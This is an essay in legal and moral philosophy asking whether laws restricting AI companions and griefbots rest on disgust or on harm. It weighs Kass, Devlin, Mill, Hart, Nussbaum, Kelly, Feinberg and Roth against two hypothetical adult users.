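Several kinds of evidence would suggest that lawmakers had presented disgust as concern about harm. They might claim more harm than they could show, as the House did with childlike dolls. They might restrict a repellent product but not a less repellent one with the same risks. They might keep a ban where the harm was absent. Or they might talk about revulsion in private and harm in official documents.

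On the second test, the laws on companions look like a response to harm. Newsom signed Adam's Law along with 12 other bills to protect children online. One of them, Lecher reports, requires social media companies to drop "addictive" features such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms. New York's 2026 law builds on an earlier law about addictive feeds, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Few people find an endless feed of videos disgusting in the way that some find a robot lover disgusting. Legislators who give the same reason for restricting both are therefore probably sincere about it.

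The result of the third test is less clear. Under Adam's Law, parents can lift the time limits and switch the chatbot's memory back on, but they can't allow simulated romance, even for a 17-year-old who seems to enjoy it. A child can sue only after suffering actual harm, but a public prosecutor can seek penalties without showing any. This looks like a rule against simulated romance itself, whether or not it causes harm.

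But many safety rules work this way. Police can fine a driver for speeding on an empty road, because a legislature can't list every case in which speed is safe. The same list of prohibited behaviour includes encouraging self-harm, which parents can't permit the chatbot to do either. Lawmakers may have thought simulated romance was too dangerous to leave to parents. If disgust was involved, it was probably disgust at sexual attention to children, which people would also feel if the attention came from a man.

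In 1997, the bioethicist Leon Kass published an essay defending repugnance as a guide to what is wrong with cloning. He later chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council and oversaw a 2002 report that recommended a ban. The report based its case on safety, the child's sense of identity, the treatment of children as manufactured products, and the effects on families and society. Kass had given many of the same reasons in his essay, so he wasn't hiding his disgust or inventing arguments for the report, even though the report can look like disgust restated in other terms. The other council members also had views of their own.

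Lawmakers can also believe the harms they exaggerate. Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla found that people presume a taboo act does harm even when a description of the act rules out harm. A member of Congress appalled by childlike dolls may therefore have believed that they lead to rape. The bill's findings would read the same whether the belief or the revulsion came first.

It would be more informative to see what lawmakers do after someone rejects their claim of harm. Something like this happened after the Supreme Court struck down the ban on computer-made images in Ashcroft in 2002. Congress passed a new law within about a year and gave further arguments about harm, including the difficulty of prosecuting people who claim that images of real children are fake. The law also banned obscene images of this kind, even drawings and sculptures, whether or not the child depicted exists.

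So when the courts rejected one argument about harm, Congress found others, as the restatement theory predicts. But it also turned openly to obscenity law, where legislators don't have to disguise revulsion at sexual material as a fear of harm because offensiveness is part of the legal test. American obscenity law covers only sexual material, so a legislator who wanted to ban griefbots out of disgust would need another reason, and harm to the bereaved would be an obvious choice.

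## Should lawmakers give weight to disgust?

If disgust were a good enough reason for a law, lawmakers would not need to present it as a fear of harm. Judges and philosophers have argued about whether disgust is enough since the nineteenth century, mostly over sex and later over cloning. The question matters most when nobody is clearly getting hurt.

Suppose that before she died, the widower's wife signed a letter agreeing to a replica, and that he talks to it alone, wearing headphones. Suppose also that a divorced woman in her forties has a chatbot as her romantic partner and doesn't want a human one. Both users are adults, and nobody else has to see or hear what they do.

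### Reasons to listen to disgust

In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998), an expanded version of his 1997 essay on cloning, Kass argues that repugnance sometimes expresses wisdom that reason can't fully state. He admits that "Revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he asks whether anyone can fully justify their horror at incest between a father and a consenting daughter, or at the mutilation of a corpse. People don't give up that horror just because they can't fully justify it, and someone who objected to incest only because of the genetic risks of inbreeding would seem to have missed the point.

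Kass claims that widespread revulsion is evidence of a wrong, so the people who dismiss it as timidity or superstition have to make their case. He doesn't conclude that everything people find revolting should be illegal. He also complains that liberals recognize only two wrongs, acting without someone's consent and injuring their body, and treat any other worry as merely "symbolic". By that standard, the wife's letter would settle the matter. Kass would probably reply that the standard leaves out what it means for a man to spend his evenings with an imitation of his dead wife.

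Some of his examples are weak. Murder and rape have obvious victims, and Royzman and colleagues found that most people who condemn incest expect it to do damage. Cutting up corpses is a better example because the dead feel nothing, but repugnance at it has changed a great deal. Roth (2007), in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*, recounts that in 1824 British anatomy teachers could legally dissect only executed murderers and got most of their corpses from an illegal trade. Today, exhibitions of partly dissected bodies attract large audiences, but taking body parts without permission still causes a scandal, as in the case of the broadcaster Alistair Cooke. So people's revulsion at dissection may have contained some wisdom, but much of it turned out to be about consent, which is easy to defend with reasons.

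In a 1959 lecture, *The Enforcement of Morals*, the British judge Patrick Devlin argued that a society may defend its shared moral ideas just as it defends its government, because both hold it together. He was responding to a government committee that had recommended legalizing sex between consenting men in private, on the grounds that some private immorality is "not the law's business" (quoted in *Social Cohesion and the Legal Enforcement of Morality*). Devlin thought lawmakers could discover a society's moral ideas by asking what an ordinary juror would think. He argued that toleration should end where ordinary people feel a certain intensity of "intolerance, indignation and disgust" (quoted in The Victorian Web's *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis*).

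Devlin wanted lawmakers to be cautious, respecting privacy and acting slowly in case the disgust passed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, legal moralists like Devlin generally treat an act's immorality as one reason to forbid it, which other reasons can outweigh.

His argument is also partly about harm. He gives weight to disgust because it shows how strongly people hold a rule, and he expects losing the rule to damage society. Simmonds (1998), in *Law and morality*, describes a similar argument, that immoral acts that hurt nobody at first may do harm later by weakening morality in general. Such predictions can be wrong. In 1967 England legalized private sex between men over 21, and English society did not collapse.

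A simpler, democratic argument is that a majority should be able to restrict something because it finds it repugnant. In 1998, Californians voted by 60% to 40% to ban the sale of horsemeat for people to eat. The voters found eating horses repugnant, and nobody had to prove that it did any damage. Roth points out that this wasn't a food safety or animal cruelty law, since people could still kill horses for other purposes and apparently sell the meat as pet food. Legislatures also limit the height of buildings to protect a pleasant view, so by the same reasoning they could limit griefbots because most people find them horrible.

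One answer is that some bans burden people more than others. A Californian who can't order horsemeat can order beef, but a widower who can't use an AI recreation of his wife's voice has no substitute for it. The more a ban intrudes on someone's private life, the less other people's votes seem enough to justify it.

### Reasons to ignore it

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to other people. He thought that if most people in a Muslim country found pork revolting and banned it for everyone, they would be interfering in personal tastes that were none of their business. He would presumably have objected to California's ban on horsemeat for the same reason.

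Mill's principle also rules out much of the neighbour's objection. Mill didn't think a person's own good was enough reason to coerce them, so even proof that the replica made the widower lonelier would not justify taking it away. The government could warn him, and it could act if the replica harmed his daughter. Mill exempted children from the principle, so it doesn't conflict with most of the new rules on companion chatbots for minors.

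The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, Devlin's best-known critic, argued that the distress of merely knowing what others do in private should not count as harm. If it did, people would be free to do only what nobody seriously minded. On his view, the widower does not harm his sister merely by disgusting her, even though disgust is unpleasant.

Hart also worried about vague laws. In 1961, English judges upheld a conviction for conspiring to corrupt public morals. Hart complained that prosecutors now only had to show that people had agreed to do or say something a jury thought might "lead another morally astray", even if the public would never encounter it. Under a law like that, a company selling griefbots couldn't know whether its product was legal until a jury had reacted to it.

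Hart thought Devlin had confused a change in a society's morality with the end of the society, and had offered no evidence that one leads to the other. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Limits of Law* mentions later scholars who defend a related argument by the sociologist Émile Durkheim as at least partly a factual claim. If they are right, researchers could look for signs that AI partners weaken trust or marriage, but they would be studying harm rather than disgust.

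Martha Nussbaum objects to giving disgust weight in law on historical grounds. In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), she argues that disgust expresses people's discomfort with their own animal bodies, and that they have repeatedly projected this disgust onto others, such as Jews, women, gay men and members of low castes. She contrasts it with indignation, which includes the thought that somebody has done wrong or caused damage. Other citizens can examine that thought in a way they cannot examine "it revolts me".

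Persecutors have also relied on claims of harm, for example when they accused Jews of poisoning wells, so a shameful history doesn't distinguish disgust from fear. Nussbaum's contrast between disgust and indignation is more useful, because indignation rests on a claim of harm that people can check, as they could by testing the water in the wells.

In *Yuck!* (2011), Daniel Kelly distrusts disgust because it evolved to give false alarms rather than miss a poison or a parasite. He thinks it later came to enforce social rules and mark out strangers but remained prone to false alarms, which would make it a poor guide to right and wrong.

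Sympathy and anger evolved too, so the fact that disgust evolved is not enough reason to dismiss it. Kelly's argument depends on how often disgust is a false alarm. Even so, a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is a reason to look in the kitchen, but not to call the fire brigade before looking. If Kelly is right about the error rate, lawmakers could treat widespread disgust at a technology as a reason to investigate it, but Kass would be wrong to put the whole burden of proof on its defenders.

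### Offence and black markets

The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought Mill's principle was slightly too strict. In *Offense to Others* (1985), he asks readers to imagine a bus ride on which other passengers do a series of revolting things. None of it injures anyone, but a passenger who has to get to work can't easily escape, and Feinberg thinks the law may sometimes prohibit such behavior.

He would have lawmakers weigh how serious the offence is against how reasonable the conduct is. An offence is more serious if it is intense, lasts a long time and would affect most people. It counts for less if people can easily avoid it, chose to risk it or are unusually sensitive. To judge how reasonable the conduct is, he would have lawmakers consider how much it matters to the person doing it, whether it has social value, and whether that person could do it somewhere else.

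By these tests, a rule against playing a replica aloud in a shared garden would be easy to defend, because the widower could go indoors, but a rule against using it with headphones would not be. Feinberg recognized that people can be deeply offended just by knowing about an act, such as the abuse of a corpse. But he argued that they can't claim the act wrongs them personally, so anyone who bans it for their sake is really enforcing morality.

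The economist Alvin Roth calls a transaction repugnant when some people want to take part in it and others think they shouldn't be allowed to. Stanford University's *What happens when markets collide with morality?* (2026) notes that he distinguishes this from disgust. In his 2007 paper, Roth compares repugnance to a technological barrier. An economist who wants to legalize kidney sales can't ignore that many people abhor them, rightly or not, just as an engineer can't ignore that surgeons don't know how to give patients pig kidneys.

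Designers can sometimes work around the barrier. American law forbids paying for kidneys, so Roth helped organize exchanges in which two patients with incompatible donors each receive a kidney from the other's donor. No money changes hands, and the exchanges did not provoke comparable repugnance. Similarly, a hospice that lent griefbots to families for free might avoid some of the hostility that a monthly subscription attracts, but only from people who object to the payment.

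Repugnance also affects whether a ban works. In *Some major themes in Moral Economics* (2026), Roth asks why buying heroin is so much easier than hiring a killer, when both can lead to a long prison sentence. Part of his answer is that most people would call the police about someone looking for a killer but not about someone looking for heroin. Few would report a neighbour for having an AI girlfriend, so a ban on adult companions would probably drive some users to unregulated services with no suicide protocol.

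Roth wants lawmakers to ask whether a ban reduces the behaviour, what else it causes, and whether regulation would serve society's goal better. But lawmakers can't determine from evidence what that goal should be. A ban that pushes bereaved people towards worse griefbots has failed if the aim is to keep them safe, but it may have succeeded if the aim is to have fewer griefbots.

### A private griefbot and an AI partner

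The table applies these arguments to the widower and the divorced woman. Most of the writers never discussed AI, so the verdicts are inferences from their writing on other subjects.

| | The widower's griefbot | The woman's AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Kass | Weak grounds for a ban, if most people accept replicas made with consent | Stronger grounds, if revulsion proves to be widespread |
| Devlin | No ban, because jurors would disagree | Probably no ban, unless people saw it as a grave threat to marriage |
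| Majority rule | A ban if enough voters want one | A ban if enough voters want one |
| Mill and Hart | No ban | No ban |
| Nussbaum | Disgust deserves no weight | Disgust deserves particular suspicion, because some of it is aimed at users |
| Kelly | Probably a false alarm set off by the thought of a corpse | Probably a false alarm about sex |
| Feinberg | No ban, because nobody else has to hear it | No ban, because nobody else has to see it |
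| Roth | A ban would reach companies but not a man who built his own | A ban would probably create a black market |

Kass and Nussbaum disagree most about the AI partner. Almost all of Eriksson and colleagues' participants called romance with a robot unnatural, and Kass looks for this sort of agreement. He also thinks that love between people draws much of its meaning from sex, children and the knowledge that they will die, and a chatbot has no part in any of these. But some of the disgust that Williams and colleagues measured was directed at the user. Nussbaum would probably see this as ordinary contempt for people who can't find a partner, whereas bereaved people usually get sympathy.

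The survey evidence doesn't fully support Kass in either case. Williams and colleagues' participants reported only moderate disgust, and surveys disagree about whether most people accept a replica made with consent. Kass found it grotesque to conceive a child as a replacement for one who had died. But his main objections to cloning concern its effects on the cloned child, and making a digital replica of a dead spouse doesn't create a child.

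Consent does not always protect a practice from a ban. Roth describes a French dwarf who earned his living by letting people throw him for entertainment. When towns banned this as an affront to human dignity, he argued that dignity meant having a job. France's highest administrative court upheld the bans in 1995, and a United Nations committee later sided with France. A legislature could likewise decide that a replica degrades the dead wife even though she asked for it to be made.

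### The 2026 exchange about moralizing AI

Psychologists who study opposition to AI have had a similar argument about their own results. After Oldemburgo de Mello published her June 2026 essay on AI's fiercest critics, a reader asked whether it was always wrong to moralize. Inzlicht replied that people should moralize as little as possible, and that when they do, their moral views should respond to evidence about consequences. He accepted that people also need some fixed rules, but warned that such rules can easily mislead them, because no evidence can refute a majority's view that homosexuality is an abomination.

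Oldemburgo de Mello hoped that critics would stay in the debate and get their facts right, because companies can easily dismiss an inaccurate complaint. In her August essay, she asks whether it is reasonable to refuse to weigh the consequences of AI.

Some refusals are plainly reasonable, such as a doctor's refusal to experiment on an unwilling patient, however many lives the results might save. Inzlicht's own example can be used against his argument. If lawmakers in the 1950s had counted only consequences, including the distress that millions of people felt at the thought of gay sex, the total might well have favoured keeping the ban. A firm rule that adults' private lives are their own would have protected gay men whatever the total.

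People can also defend firm rules about AI. In *We should not make human-like AI*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) argues that it would be wrong to deliberately make an AI that behaves like a human, whether or not it is a person. If it isn't a person, it still evokes feelings that are fitting only towards persons, including the recognition that someone has dignity. This objection would count against both the griefbot and the AI partner, even if their users were thriving. But it concerns what people should make, and a law against making such AI would need a further argument.

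Argument can change a person's mind about a principle of this kind, even when data can't. Someone could ask Pruss whether novels and films also draw out feelings for people who don't exist, and he would have to explain the difference. If the widower's son would let a biographer quote his mother's letters without her permission, someone could ask him why a program shouldn't imitate them. He might answer that a biographer doesn't speak as her. A person who can give answers like that, and would change position if they failed, is reasoning, even if no study of griefbot users would sway him.

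Doubting people's motives doesn't settle whether their principles are sound. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, in *why smart people make weak arguments*, think many intellectuals attack AI because it threatens their income and status, but accept that this motive doesn't refute the attacks. To separate the complaint that AI companies steal from artists from other objections, they imagine an equally capable system that engineers built without using any artists' work. That system could still damage human culture, so the worry about culture doesn't depend on theft. The sister could try a similar test by asking herself whether she would mind an actor reading her sister-in-law's letters aloud.

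### If disgust contains a belief about harm

If Gray and Schein are right that people who condemn an act always perceive a victim, the sister's disgust comes with a belief that the replica hurts someone, even though she denies it. Lawmakers could find out whom she believes it hurts and check whether it does, rather than having to choose between trusting her feeling and ignoring it.

This would undercut Kass's claim that the wisdom in repugnance is beyond the power of reason to state. It would also weaken Nussbaum's contrast between disgust and indignation, since both would contain a thought that other people could examine. Historians could then test Kelly's worry about false alarms by looking at technologies that once revolted people and counting how often the harm they feared appeared.

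Lawmakers who give weight to disgust would have to avoid counting it twice. If someone believes an AI replica is dangerous only because it disgusts her, her belief gives them no reason to act beyond the disgust itself. A thousand people with the same reaction wouldn't add much evidence of danger either, unless some of them had seen how replicas affect their users.

Some of the beliefs would also be impossible to check. If the sister thinks the replica hurts her brother or his daughter, a committee could commission a study of bereaved families. But no study could show whether it hurts the dead woman, so if that is the sister's belief, the committee would have to decide how much the signed letter should count.
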